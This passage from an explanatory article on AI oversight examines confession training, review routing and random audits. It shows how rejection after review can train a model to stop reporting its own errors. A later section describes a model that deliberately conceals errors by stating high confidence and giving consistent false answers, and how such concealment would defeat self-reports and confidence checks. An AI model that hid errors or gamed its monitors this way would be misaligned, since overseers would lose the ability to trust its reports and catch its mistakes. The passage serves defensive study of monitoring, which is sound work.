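The tests did not suit confessions well, because several measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which a model may not consider a fault. The researchers expect tests of reward hacking to be a fairer comparison. They regard confessions and chains of thought as complementary, because training rewards the confession for honesty, while the chain of thought only has to help with the task and may reveal problems that the confession form does not cover. But a monitor doesn't necessarily judge better when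 it reads more text, so an operator should test the combination before relying on it. The experiment also had no routing signal or human reviewer, so it can't show how many errors would remain with both in place.

### When a confession leads to rejection

Confession training depends on not penalizing the model for admitting a fault. Routing can introduce such a penalty, because a confession sends the answer to a reviewer, who may reject it, and a developer may later train the model on the answers that reviewers accepted.

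Suppose training gives a wrong answer a reward of 1 if it gets through and 0 if a reviewer catches it. In the example, routing sends 70% of wrong answers to review and the reviewer catches 80% of those, so a wrong answer with no confession gets through 44% of the time. A wrong answer with a confession always goes to review and gets through 20% of the time, so training would favour not confessing.

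The pressure is strongest where self-reports are most useful. A wrong answer that scores above the threshold always gets through if the model doesn't report the error, but has only a 20% chance of getting through if it does. Training would therefore discourage the self-reports that catch what routing misses. Over time, the two methods would miss more of the same errors, even if their misses were independent when the operator first measured them.

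This can happen without an explicit penalty. If a developer trains a model to imitate accepted outputs and their self-reports, most of the examples will contain clean reports, and the model may learn to write clean reports even when the answer has errors. Stated confidence has the same weakness when low confidence leads to review and rejection.

One remedy is to keep review outcomes out of training, but that wastes useful corrections. Another is to reward answers based only on randomly selected audits. Confessing an error then doesn't affect whether the answer is audited, and if the auditor judges the answer without seeing the confession, it doesn't affect whether the answer is rejected either. The developer can still use the confession afterwards, rewarding the model when its confession matches the auditor's findings.

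### A model that hides its errors

The overlap calculation assumes that errors are accidental. A model that conceals errors on purpose would leave them out of its self-report and could also state high confidence in them. If it gave the same false answer every time, agreement among its samples would be high too. Token probabilities are harder to manipulate, but a model trained to give a false answer may give it with high probability. In the worst case, both methods would miss every concealed error, however well they worked together on accidental ones.

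The operator then needs evidence that the model doesn't produce or control. For an agent, one source is the log of its tool calls, which Smyth and colleagues used to expose false claims that reviews were complete. A second model can help if it doesn't share the first one's errors or its reasons for hiding them. Detectors that read a model's internal activity are harder for the model to influence than its words, but they have to be trained on the relevant kind of concealment. Hopkins and colleagues found that trained lie detectors did poorly on new kinds of lie.

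Audit samples don't depend on the model's cooperation if the operator draws them after the model has finished and gives it no way to predict the selection. They work well against frequent concealment. Suppose 10,000 outputs go out unreviewed, an auditor checks 400 at random, and the auditor notices 60% of the hidden faults in those 400. The chance of finding at least one fault is about 91% if the 10,000 outputs contain 100 hidden faults, but only about 22% if they contain 10.

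An audit also cannot stop a single harmful output, because it takes place after the output has gone out. Actions that are hard to reverse therefore still need a check beforehand, whatever the routing score and even if the model reports no errors.
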